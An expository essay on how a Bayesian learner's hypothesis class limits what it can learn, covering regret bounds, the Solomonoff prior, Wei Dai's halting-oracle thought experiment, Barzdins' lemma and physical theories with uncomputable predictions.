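# How an AI's hypothesis class limits what it can learn about exotic physics and claims

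## What it means for a prior to exclude a world

Bayesian learning revises beliefs by the rules of probability. A learner, such as a person, a statistical program or an idealised AI system, starts with a set of possible worlds and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities as observations come in. Much of the mathematical theory of ideal learners uses this method because it comes with strong guarantees that, with enough data, the learner's predictions will become as good as those of someone who knew the truth from the start. These guarantees usually require the true world to be in the initial set, since no amount of evidence can add it later.

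A prior may exclude only a minor variant of a world that the learner does consider. The more interesting omissions are whole kinds of world: physics that no computer can simulate, events that happen by chance and follow no deeper law, and universes too large for the learner to model. The effect of an omission ranges from none to permanent error. Working out the effect takes a little mathematics, and most of the examples use coin tossing.

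### Bayes' rule on a short list

A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of possible worlds to which it gives positive probability. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to every possible run of observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with a fair coin and a deck of cards in a fixed order. Heads has probability one half whatever came before, while at each draw the next card in the order has probability 1 and every other card has probability 0. The weights the learner puts on its hypotheses before seeing data are its *prior*, and the weights afterwards are its *posterior*.

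Write $w_i$ for the prior weight of hypothesis $i$, and $\nu_i(x)$ for the probability that this hypothesis gives to the data $x$. To predict, the learner averages its hypotheses by weight, which yields the mixture $\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j \nu_j(x)$. To learn, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

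A weight of zero stays at zero, since zero times anything is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expeditions as its running example. They observed the Sun bending light as general relativity predicted. The more surprising the observation, the more a physicist's confidence in the theory should rise, "unless it is zero to begin with".

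Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it lands heads three times in four, and gives each a prior weight of one half. In fact the coin has two heads. Every toss lands heads, which multiplies the weight of the fair coin by 1/2 and that of the three-quarters coin by 3/4. The odds in favour of the three-quarters coin therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 each time, reaching about 58 to 1 after ten tosses and about 3,300 to 1 after twenty. The two-headed hypothesis predicts every toss perfectly, but its weight stays at zero because the prior left it out. The learner becomes more and more certain of a false hypothesis, and continues to give tails a chance of about one in four however many heads it sees.

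If the two-headed coin instead gets a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, roughly one in a million, and the rest stays as it was, hardly anything changes for the first few dozen tosses. At the 46th head the two-headed coin overtakes the three-quarters coin, and by the 60th it has 98% of the weight. Raising its prior weight from zero to one in a million makes a far bigger difference here than raising it from one in a million to one half.

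A learning problem is *realizable* when the learner's hypothesis class contains the true process, and the learner is *misspecified* when it does not. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe realizability as a common assumption, known in game theory as the "grain of truth", and doubt that it can hold for any agent that is part of the world it models. Such an agent is smaller than its world and has no room for a complete description of it.

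### Keeping score

Measuring how much a missing hypothesis hurts a learner's predictions requires a way to score them. The usual choice is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened. The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Giving the actual outcome probability 1/2 results in a loss of 1 bit, 3/4 in a loss of 0.415 bits, 1 in no loss, and 0 in an infinite loss. Because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, their losses add, so the learner's total log loss on a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. A learner's *regret* against a particular rival is its own total loss minus the rival's on the same data.

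*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with one distribution, $q$, when another, $p$, is true:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If the true coin is two-headed, the KL divergence is 0.415 bits for the three-quarters coin and 1 bit for the fair one. The three-quarters coin is then the *best-fitting hypothesis*, the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, and the misspecified learner above settled on it. The order of the two distributions matters because if the true coin landed heads three times in four, anyone predicting with the two-headed hypothesis would suffer an infinite loss at the first tail.

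The table below gives the total log loss of three learners as an unbroken run of heads gets longer. For a two-headed coin, a predictor that always gives heads probability 1 has zero loss, so these figures are also the learners' regret relative to that predictor.

| Heads in a row | Fair and three-quarters coins only | The same two, plus the two-headed coin at weight $2^{-20}$ | Every bias from 0 to 1, with belief spread evenly |
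|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 bits | 5.1 bits | 3.5 bits |
| 100 | 42.5 bits | 20.0 bits | 6.7 bits |
| 1,000 | 416 bits | 20.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 415,038 bits | 20.0 bits | 19.9 bits |

The learner in the last column spreads its belief evenly over a continuum of biases, so it gives weight to intervals, such as "between 0.9 and 1", but zero to every single point. Under Bayes' rule, it can therefore never come to believe that the coin has two heads. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the same difficulty with Pierre-Simon Laplace's treatment of drawing balls from an urn, and with ravens. However many black ravens such a learner sees, its probability that *all* ravens are black remains zero. Yet its predictions are excellent, and after 1,000 heads it gives the next head a probability of 1,001/1,002. Its total loss grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of tosses.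 It takes about a million tosses for that loss to reach that of the learner that gave the right answer a prior probability of one in a million.

So assigning zero probability to one hypothesis can be nearly harmless for prediction if the learner gives some probability to similar hypotheses. In the first column, the learner has no similar hypotheses to rely on, and its total loss grows by the same amount with every toss.

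### The broadest class anyone has proposed

A prior that excludes no worlds must still favour some over others if a learner is to learn from it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that take each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner gives all such functions equal weight and then observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them take 0 to any given value. The same is true of every other number the learner has not yet seen, so it has learned nothing about where those numbers go.

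One way to limit a prior's hypotheses without dropping anything that looks like a law is to admit every world that a computer could produce. A sequence is *computable* if some program prints its terms one after another without end, as programs do for the digits of $\pi$. A probability law is computable if some program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the law gives to any finite run of observations. This second definition is broader because it includes chance. A fair coin follows a computable law, although the record of its tosses will almost surely not be a computable sequence. Some precisely defined sequences are also not computable, such as the one whose $n$th term is 1 if the $n$th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever.

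Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over computable worlds in 1964, and Leonid Levin later put it on a rigorous footing. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The *Solomonoff prior* of a sequence $x$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$ but would not if their last bit were removed. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the contribution. Up to a constant factor, the same prior is a weighted mixture over all programs that make predictions, including probabilistic ones, with a weight of about $2^{-K}$ on a law whose shortest description takes $K$ bits. Simple worlds get more weight than complicated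 ones, and every computable world gets some. The hypothesis "All ravens are black" also gets a positive weight. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) counts this among the prior's main advantages over the usual continuous priors.

The weights depend on the choice of computer. For any two fixed machines, they differ by at most a constant factor, because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for a given sequence, a suitable choice of two machines can produce any ratio between its two probabilities. A world with weight $2^{-20}$ on one machine might have weight $2^{-2000}$ on another, but its weight will not be zero on either.

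The prior gives zero weight to every law that no program can calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that formally adding all such laws to the class would change no predictions, since their weight would be zero. This does not trouble them much, because they think every known physical system is computable. Sterkenburg is less comfortable, because calling the class universal commits one to the view that nature produces only computable processes, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who observed in 1985 that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

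No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior itself. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable substitute for it fails on some computable sequence.

### When the truth is on the list

If the problem is realizable, so that the true law $\mu$ has some positive weight $w$, then with probability 1 the learner's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones. Sterkenburg derives this consistency theorem for Bayesian prediction from a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires that the learner never give probability zero to an event that has positive probability under the truth. Any positive weight on the truth is enough to meet this requirement, since $\xi$ is then at least $w\mu$.

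The phrase "with probability 1" allows for exceptions. A fair coin could in principle land heads forever, although the probability of this is zero. A learner with the two-headed coin on its list would then become nearly certain that each next flip will be heads.

Rathmanner and Hutter also bound the speed of convergence. In a world with no randomness, the probabilities that the learner gives to wrong answers, summed over all steps, total at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 13.9 for a weight of $2^{-20}$. For random worlds, a similar bound limits the expected total of the squared differences between the square roots of the learner's probabilities and those of the true probabilities. A small prior weight therefore slows learning but does not prevent it. The theorem is about predictions, so the learner need not identify the true hypothesis, and cannot do so if another hypothesis agrees with it about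 everything the learner will ever observe.

With the Solomonoff prior, the theorem covers every computable law. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds on this to define AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a version of the Solomonoff prior. The only assumption about the environment is that its law is computable.

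### A bound for every sequence

Consistency is no help when the truth is missing. There is another guarantee that does not need it, and the derivation takes two lines. Let $x$ be any finite sequence and let hypothesis $i$ have weight $w_i > 0$. Then

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The upper line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the lower line, so the learner's total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$. This difference in loss is the learner's regret against hypothesis $i$.

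None of this depends on where $x$ came from. It may be computable or uncomputable, random or not, and, as Ebtekar and colleagues stress, an adversary may have chosen it.

A rival that starts with weight $2^{-20}$ can never lead the learner by more than $\log_2 2^{20} = 20$ bits, however many observations there are. That averages to at most 0.02 bits per observation over a thousand observations, and 0.00002 over a million. In the middle column of the table, the loss climbs to 20 bits and stops. Demski and Garrabrant explain this in terms of trust in experts. Whenever the rival predicts better than the mixture, its weight goes up, and by the time its lead is close to 20 bits it has nearly all the weight, so the learner is in effect copying it. The learner can still beat the rival by any margin.

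Even the Solomonoff prior predicts slightly worse than specialized predictors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds, for example, that on an endless string of zeros the prior always incurs some loss, while a machine that prints only zeros incurs none. The prior's total loss is finite, as the bound requires.

The bound also explains why leaving out uncomputable laws may do little harm to prediction. Imagine a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's class has exactly that bias. But the even-spread learner from the table predicts well on coins of any bias, and it has a decent weight because it is a short program. The Solomonoff prior can therefore do worse than this learner by at most a fixed number of bits. Rathmanner and Hutter state the general result that if some computable predictor converges to the truth in KL divergence in an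 uncomputable world, the Solomonoff prior does too.

For this reason Demski and Garrabrant resist saying that AIXI assumes a computable world. On their reading, it assumes that the set of possible algorithms, meaning the competitors we measure it against, is computable. Sterkenburg questions this kind of defence, because if only computable predictors count as possible methods, then the mixture of all of them, which no program can run, does not count either. That seems right as a criticism of the Solomonoff prior as a method to follow. The inequality still holds, though, since it applies to any mixture, including small ones that run on a laptop.

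The bound limits regret only against hypotheses whose prior weight $w$ is above zero. The learner with only two coins on its list never has more than 1 bit of regret against the three-quarters coin. But after a thousand tosses it is 416 bits behind the two-headed coin, and no bound applies there because $w$ is zero and $\log_2(1/w)$ has no finite value. Low regret also doesn't guarantee that predictions converge on every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that a mixture can fail to converge on a particular sequence even though one of its members does.

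A learner might care about more than log loss. Demski and Garrabrant list what can still go wrong without realizability: the posterior may oscillate forever, stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities or causes may be badly off. The optimality results they knew of for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assumed that the true environment was in the class.

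Finite data can sometimes reveal that a prior has excluded the true world. With the two-headed coin, an observer can detect the exclusion by counting tails. The three-quarters hypothesis predicts about 250 in a thousand tosses, and there are none. Total log loss would not have revealed the problem, because the learner expected to lose around 811 bits and lost only 416. The learner's posterior doesn't reveal it either, because it compares the hypotheses on the list only with one another.

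Learners that exclude the true world also differ in whether their losses shrink with more data. The two-coin learner loses 0.415 bits on every toss, however many it sees. The even-spread learner also always assigns zero probability to a two-headed coin, but it loses only about 0.0014 bits on the toss after the thousandth head, and less on each one after that.

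## A black box said to solve the halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can sort all programs correctly into these two groups. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself finish, and then did the opposite. A *halting oracle* is a device that gives the right answer for every program. It would be valuable because many questions in mathematics come down to whether some program stops. For example, a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. But no program can calculate all of a halting oracle's answers, so the Solomonoff prior gives zero weight to the law that a device is a halting oracle.

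Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, told a story in which aliens inform Earth that some fundamental laws of physics are not computable and offer to sell black boxes that answer one halting question an hour. They give away one sample but forbid anyone to open it. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no fault. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. This AI has the Solomonoff prior. It declares that halting oracles have zero probability, so the sample must have got every answer right by chance.

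Dai, a computer engineer, concluded that the prior does not fully capture what people mean by induction, because some evidence would convince people that the box works. A stronger prior does not obviously help. Replacing the ordinary computer in Solomonoff's definition with one that has a halting oracle produces a prior that gives zero weight to devices that solve the halting problem for computers with that oracle, and the same problem recurs at every level above. Dai had earlier proposed skipping all the levels by measuring complexity in the language of set theory. Even that prior gives zero weight to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory. Dai thought such a device was very unlikely but not impossible.

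The AI in the story has already made a mistake, whether or not physics allows such a box.

### What a million answers cost

The AI is right that its prior rules out halting oracles, but that doesn't mean the box was lucky. Chance is only one of the hypotheses in the AI's class, and it fits badly. If each answer is a fair coin toss, any particular run of a million answers has probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which is a log loss of a million bits. The AI should attribute the successes to chance only if no other hypothesis in its class does better.

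A count of how many programs halt does far better. Suppose that the first, third, fourth and seventh of eight programs halt. Someone who has no box, but knows that exactly four halt, can find out which ones by running all eight in parallel, one step of each in turn. The third program stops after 2 steps, the first after 10, the seventh after 500 and the fourth after 90,000. Four have now stopped, so the others never will. The count therefore determines all eight answers, and since it has nine possible values, from zero to eight, it takes only $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits to state.

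For $n$ programs the count takes $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. For a million programs that is 19.9 bits.

The same trick limits the losses of the *Solomonoff predictor*, an ideal learner that predicts with the Solomonoff prior. A program of $\ell$ bits whose output begins with the data adds $2^{-\ell}$ to the prior probability of those data, so the predictor's total log loss is at most $\ell$ bits. One such program combines a routine for running programs in parallel with two numbers. The first is the number of programs to cover, which takes the fewest bits to write if it is a power of two. For a million answers, $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 is enough, and the exponent 20 takes 9 bits in a simple code that marks its own end. The second is how many of those programs halt, which takes 21 bits. The predictor's total loss on a million answers is therefore at most 30 bits plus the length of the routine.

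The same routine works for a list of any length. The routine's length depends on the choice of universal computer, but suppose it is 2,000 bits. Pure chance then becomes the worse explanation after about 2,020 answers at the latest, which is twelve weeks of testing at one question an hour. After that, the predictor needs only about one more bit each time the list doubles.

The scientists don't have to take the programs in order. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so about 1,001 bits are enough to state how many of them halt. That number is enough to determine whether each of them halts.

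Barzdiņš (1968) published the general result, now called Barzdins' lemma, in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong...*. It applies to every recursively enumerable set, meaning a set whose members some program can list one by one, even if no program can identify all the non-members. The halting programs form such a set because one can run all programs in parallel and list each one as it stops. Peter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) prove the upper bound by the same counting argument, and also show that some sets require at least $\log_2 n$ bits. If a description must also specify where the list of answers ends, the required length can rise to $2\log_2 n$, or 40 bits for a million answers. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, proved that no smaller limit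 holds for all such sets. A predictor does not need these extra bits because it does not have to know where the list ends.

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi observe in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* that the lemma gives a quantitative difference between computable and recursively enumerable sets. Once $n$ is known, describing the first $n$ terms of a computable sequence takes a constant number of bits, while describing the first $n$ halting answers takes a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

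### A very patient computer

Nobody knows the right count in advance, so the predictor needs a program for every possible count. If a program's count is too low, it stops waiting too early and wrongly lists at least one halting program as endless, which the box's answer then contradicts. If its count is too high, it waits forever for one more program to halt and never prints its answers. Only the program with the right count keeps matching the box.

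The surviving program describes a world in which the box is an ordinary computer that runs programs for a very long time before answering. In any finite list of programs, the slowest one that halts takes some number of steps $K$. A machine that runs every program for $K$ steps, and answers "never" for those still going, gives the same answers as a halting oracle for that list. As the list gets longer, it eventually includes slower programs, so $K$ rises, and it eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. The predictor therefore has to keep replacing its model of the box with one that runs programs for longer, and these replacements account for its slowly growing loss.

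No amount of testing can prove that the box solves the halting problem. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, the logician Martin Davis imagined the unveiling of the first working hypercomputer, a machine that computes what ordinary computers cannot. The audience watches it print numbers. However long they stay, they see only a finite list, and every finite list is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many uncomputable ones.

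### Digits that nobody can predict

Not every uncomputable box is so easy to follow. Suppose that the aliens also sell one that prints the binary digits of *Chaitin's constant*, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Feed coin flips to a universal computer on which every program marks its own end. The constant is the probability that the computer eventually halts:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

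The constant contains the same information as the list of halting answers, in the shortest possible form. Anyone who knows its first $n$ binary digits can settle the halting problem for all programs of up to $n$ bits. They run every program in parallel and, whenever a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits stops, add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total. Once the total passes the number given by the $n$ digits, no program of $n$ bits or fewer that is still running can stop, because it would push the total above $\Omega$. Twenty digits are therefore enough to settle the question for up to $2^{20}$ programs, about a million.

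This packing leaves nothing for a predictor to exploit, as Gács shows in a short proof. A short routine can use the $n$ digits to find every program of up to $n$ bits that halts, collect all their outputs, and print the first string missing from the collection. No program of $n$ bits or fewer prints that string. But the routine and the digits together do, so the digits must take at least $n$ bits to describe, up to a constant. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss on a million digits is therefore a million bits, up to a constant, which is no better than guessing coin flips.

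So the AI in Dai's story would have had a point if the aliens had been selling only this box. Although the digits follow an exact mathematical definition, the AI can do no better than treat them as random.

Suppose two such boxes take turns printing digits. The law "the first box tosses a fair coin and the second box repeats the result" is computable and short. The predictor soon gives the second box's digits almost no chance of differing from the first's, so its total loss on a thousand digits from each box is about 1,000 bits instead of 2,000. The first box's digits remain noise to the predictor, but it can learn to use them to predict the halting answers from the aliens' other product, since a short program turns twenty digits of $\Omega$ into a million such answers.

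### The believer in the mixture

Dai returned to the problem four years later in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), writing that there was no reason to assume, as the Solomonoff prior does, that the universe is computable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the prior doesn't assume this, and that its purpose is to do as well as any computable probability distribution someone might put over the universe. A person who reasons about uncomputable things still reasons by some process, and if that process is computable, it is already one of the programs in the mixture.

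Suppose a scientist has seen the aliens' box succeed often enough to trust it. She expects every program it has marked "never" to still be running tomorrow, and she bets accordingly. If her brain is computable, so is the rule she uses to turn past observations into bets. The Solomonoff predictor gives that rule positive weight, so by the regret bound she can outperform the predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. Her belief in uncomputable physics gives her no lasting advantage, even though the predictor has no hypothesis that matches it.

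Dai accepted this for ordinary humans, then considered a person with a halting oracle wired into their mind. That person could think uncomputable thoughts and would in effect have an uncomputable prior, which might be better than Solomonoff's. Dai initially thought a Bayesian agent could not do the same, because it is not supposed to change its prior. But the agent could build or buy the device, and perhaps the two together would count as a larger agent with a better prior. Dai left open whether they would.

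Whether a person with the box can beat the predictor seems to depend on whether the predictor also sees the box's output. If it does, the person is equivalent to a computable rule that takes the box's answers as part of its data, and such rules are in the mixture. If the person keeps the answers private, they can beat the predictor, but so can anyone with private information. The more serious rival is a mind that is itself uncomputable and has no visible box. No program in the mixture imitates it, so nothing bounds its lead. It could predict each digit of Chaitin's constant and gain about one bit on the predictor every time.

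In the same exchange, Abram Demski pointed out that some uncomputable priors do at least as well as Solomonoff's on everything, up to a constant, so Yudkowsky's argument does not show that Solomonoff's is the best. Demski later agreed that a prior someone has to approximate on a computer could not strictly beat Solomonoff's at prediction, but still wanted a prior with other good properties, including "explicit recognition of a halting oracle in the environment" when the evidence is strong enough.

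### Whether predicting like a believer is believing

The argument resumed in 2010 under Dai's post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, which asks why humans can do philosophy and gives an example of a mind that cannot. An AI that maximizes expected utility with the universal prior "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong", whereas humans apparently had realized it.

One commenter argued that however many hard mathematical problems the halting box solved, such an AI could never believe it was an oracle, whereas a human would soon be convinced. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would predict the box, and everything else the box's answers bear on, as well as the human would. Someone else suggested that defining "believe" would remove the problem, since an AI that learns to rely on the box believes in it in every way that matters. Another participant objected that the AI might perfectly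 predict what the human would say about the box and still think the human mistaken. Someone replied that the mixture works differently, because it contains the human's method for predicting the box itself and raises that method's weight whenever it predicts well.

Dai maintained that a difference remains, because a human can give a better probability to the statement "this black box is a halting-problem oracle". Dai granted that the statement does not predict any experience.

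Over many doublings of the list, the predictor loses on average at most about one bit per doubling. Spread over the second million answers, one bit is equivalent to about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of error on each. The predictor is therefore nearly certain of the next answer, and it gives roughly even odds, on average, that the next million will all be right. Yet its probability that the box is right about every program is zero and will stay zero, like the even-spread learner's probability that all ravens are black.

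An agent that cares only about what it will observe has no use for the belief that the box will never make a mistake, because no observation ever depends on it. The belief might matter to an agent whose goals refer to mathematical truth, or to parts of the world that it will never see. Suppose the box answers "never" for the search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. An agent that believes the box is always right takes the matter as proved, while an agent that only predicts observations expects the search to have found nothing by any date on which it might look. Yudkowsky allowed in the same discussion that an agent reasoning in symbols could sometimes make better decisions in an uncomputable world, as in a betting game that Dai had devised, though not better predictions of experience. Dai's argument seems to establish about that much, which is less than the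 story of the fraud-protection AI suggests.

### An AI that has to finish its calculations

The Solomonoff predictor is an ideal that no program can run. A real AI must make its predictions in limited time, and the second half of Barzdins' lemma is much less encouraging for such an AI.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* that there is a recursively enumerable set whose first $n$ membership answers are hard to compress under any computable time limit. Any description of those answers that a computer can unpack within the limit must be at least a constant fraction of $n$ bits long. The fraction depends on the limit but is always above zero. Whether a number belongs to the set is a halting question, since a program can search for the number and stop when it finds it. The 30-bit description still exists, but unpacking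 it means waiting for the last halting program to stop, which can take longer than any limit a program could calculate beforehand.

The same holds for prediction, because anyone can turn a predictor into a compression method whose output is about as long as the predictor's total log loss. A computable AI therefore keeps losing some fixed fraction of a bit per answer, on average, on this list of questions. If the fraction were a tenth, the AI would lose 100,000 bits on a million answers, far more than the ideal predictor would.

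Uncomputability is only part of the problem, because an AI with limited time can do almost as badly in a computable world as with the aliens' box. Daylight and colleagues also prove that for every computable time limit there are infinitely many computable sequences whose first $n$ terms need at least $n/4 - \log_2 n$ bits to describe within that limit. Without the limit, and given $n$, a constant number of bits would be enough.

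Such an AI can still check the box's answers afterwards. Suppose it submits 10,000 programs whose behaviour it cannot predict, and the box answers "halts" for 4,000 of them. The AI then runs all 10,000 for a year, and 300 stop, all of them among the 4,000. If the box answered "halts" at random 40% of the time, the probability of this would be $0.4^{300}$, or about $2^{-397}$. The AI can safely reject chance without an uncomputable hypothesis. The results fit a short computable law that no program the box has marked "never" will stop while anyone is watching.

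If the box answers "never" and the program later stops, the box was wrong. Running the program can't expose a false "halts" answer, because however long it has run, it might still stop later. In the example, 3,700 of the "halts" answers remain unconfirmed after a year, and the AI can only keep waiting.

*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) shows that no cleverer test can get round this. Its theorem covers theories that fix every observation in advance, where each observation has finitely many possible values, such as yes or no. If a computable method can verify such a theory in the limit, the theory's predictions must be computable. Verifying in the limit means that the method's verdict settles permanently on "true" if and only if the theory is true. The method may change its verdict any number of times before then, and it need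 not signal when the verdict is final. The predictions of "this box answers every halting question correctly" are not computable, so no computable AI can verify that claim even by this lenient standard.

The result fails when a single observation can take infinitely many values. Kelly and Schulte construct a theory whose predictions are far beyond what any computer can calculate, but which a computer is certain to refute if it is false. This suggests asking the aliens for a better box, one that answers "never" or "within this many steps" when asked whether a program halts. Running the program would then expose a wrong answer of either kind in finite time. In *On the falsifiability of hypercomputation, part 2*, Jessica Taylor considers Vanessa Kosoy's objection that real observers receive only finitely many bits at a time, so the box would have to give the number of steps digit by digit. A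 faulty box could then print digits forever, and the AI could never identify this as an error.

### Whether to buy

The ideal predictor would let the sale go ahead. It expects the sample box to keep giving right answers, with a tiny chance of error on each, and families with ordinary computers could make good use of such boxes. It would still have to consider whether the boxes for sale are as good as the sample, but that depends on the aliens' honesty, and the same question arises with any free trial. The predictor itself would hardly want a box, because once it had seen a few thousand answers, further ones would almost never surprise it.

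A computable AI has more to gain, because it can't work out the answers for itself. It could reasonably buy the box to save itself work, at a price that reflects the box's record on answers that someone has checked. It should pay nothing extra for the aliens' assurance that the box is right about every program, because it can never confirm that. To value the box this way, the AI needs a hypothesis class that includes laws connecting the box's answers to what programs later do. An AI whose class treated the answers as unrelated to everything else would mistakenly put the successes down to chance and refuse to buy the box, like the AI in the story, because its class left out a simple computable law.

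Such an AI has another reason to buy the box, because a genuine one would let it calculate the Solomonoff prior to any accuracy. The prior is uncomputable only because no program can determine which programs will go on to print more output, and a halting oracle can. At one question an hour, though, the first prediction would take a long time.

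## Physical theories whose predictions no program can calculate

A real halting oracle would need physics that no computer can simulate. The *physical Church-Turing thesis* says that no such physics exists. According to this thesis, for any physical system, some program could calculate to any desired accuracy what the system will do, or the probability of each outcome if chance is involved. The original Church-Turing thesis says only that a program can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules.

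Geroch and Hartle (1986) made this claim precise enough to examine in *Computability and Physical Theories*. They call a number *measurable* in a theory if a technician with raw materials and a finite list of instructions could find it to within any given error. The number $\pi$ is measurable, since the technician can turn a metal disc on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter. The materials must be unprepared, because a pair of rods already cut to the right lengths would make any number measurable. Every computable number is measurable, because the instructions can tell the technician to build a computer. The physical Church-Turing thesis requires the converse, that every measurable number a theory specifies is computable.

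Geroch and Hartle think this holds for the familiar theories, whose differential equations a computer can solve in small steps. But a future theory might predict a number such as

$$K = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{\alpha_n}{3^n}$$

where $\alpha_n$ is 1 if the $n$th program in some fixed list halts and 0 if it does not. This is a definite number between 0 and 1/2, but a program that could calculate it to any accuracy would solve the halting problem.

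### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation, which describes sound and light, can have an uncomputable solution. They found a wave whose starting height a program can calculate everywhere, but no program can calculate its height later.

A version of their example produces $K$. Suppose a wave starts at rest, looks the same in every direction from a central point, and travels at speed 1. If its starting height at distance $r$ is $f(r)$, its height at the centre at time $t$ is

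$$u(0,t) = f(t) + t\,f'(t)$$

The slope $f'$ comes in because the wave focuses as it converges on the centre. Now go through the list of programs and, for each program $n$ that halts, add a ripple to $f$ in the region around $r=1$:

$$3^{-n}\,2^{-s}\,\sin\bigl(2^{s}(r-1)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the number of steps the program takes. At $r=1$ each ripple has height 0 and slope $3^{-n}$, so $f(1)=0$ and $f'(1)=K$. The wave's height at the centre at time 1 is therefore exactly $K$. A program can still calculate the starting height to any accuracy, because the ripples from programs that run for more than $s$ steps add less than $2^{-s}$ to it in total.

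Preparing the wave is the idealised step. If program 3 halts after 100 steps, and heights are in metres, its ripple is about $3\times10^{-32}$ metres high, while an atom is around $10^{-10}$ metres across. Yet this ripple adds 1/27 of a metre to the final height. A technician who controls the starting height only to within some error, however small, could get almost any result. Controlling the slope as well would solve that problem, but the instructions would then have to specify the slope at $r=1$, which is $K$. So the example doesn't make $K$ measurable. Geroch and Hartle expected wave theories to pass their test for computability, although they noted that the technician would need a lot of control over the starting conditions.

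### A computer with forever to run

General relativity suggests a way to build the halting box. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a traveller can follow a path that takes infinitely long by their own clock but lies entirely in the past of an event that someone else can reach in a finite time. Physicists call these solutions Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. The interior of an idealised rotating black hole is one example.

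To use one, someone sends a computer along the endless path to run a program and send a signal if the program halts. An observer travels to the special event. If a signal has arrived by the time the observer gets there, the program halted. If not, the program will never halt. No program can calculate, for every program the computer might carry, whether the observer receives a signal.

This needs a computer that never breaks down or runs out of memory. The observer also receives an infinite history in a finite time, so later signals arrive at ever higher frequencies and energies. Stray radiation would gain energy in the same way, and physicists widely expect it to destroy this part of a real black hole.

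### Materials with an undecidable energy gap

The *spectral gap* of a quantum material is the energy it needs to rise from its lowest energy level to the next. A material is gapless if its energy levels form a continuum starting at the lowest. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no program can always tell, from the forces between neighbouring particles, whether a material is gapped or gapless.

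"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes a material for every whole number $n$, a flat square lattice with the same interactions throughout. If a certain universal computer halts on input $n$, the material has an energy gap of at least 1 above its lowest state, and otherwise it is gapless. The quantum state encodes many copies of the computation, laid out along a tiling that contains squares of ever larger sizes. Each copy with enough room to halt adds a little energy, and the number of such copies grows with the area of the lattice. If the computer halts, the total energy of these states therefore grows without limit, which leaves a separate state with energy zero as the lowest, with a gap above it.

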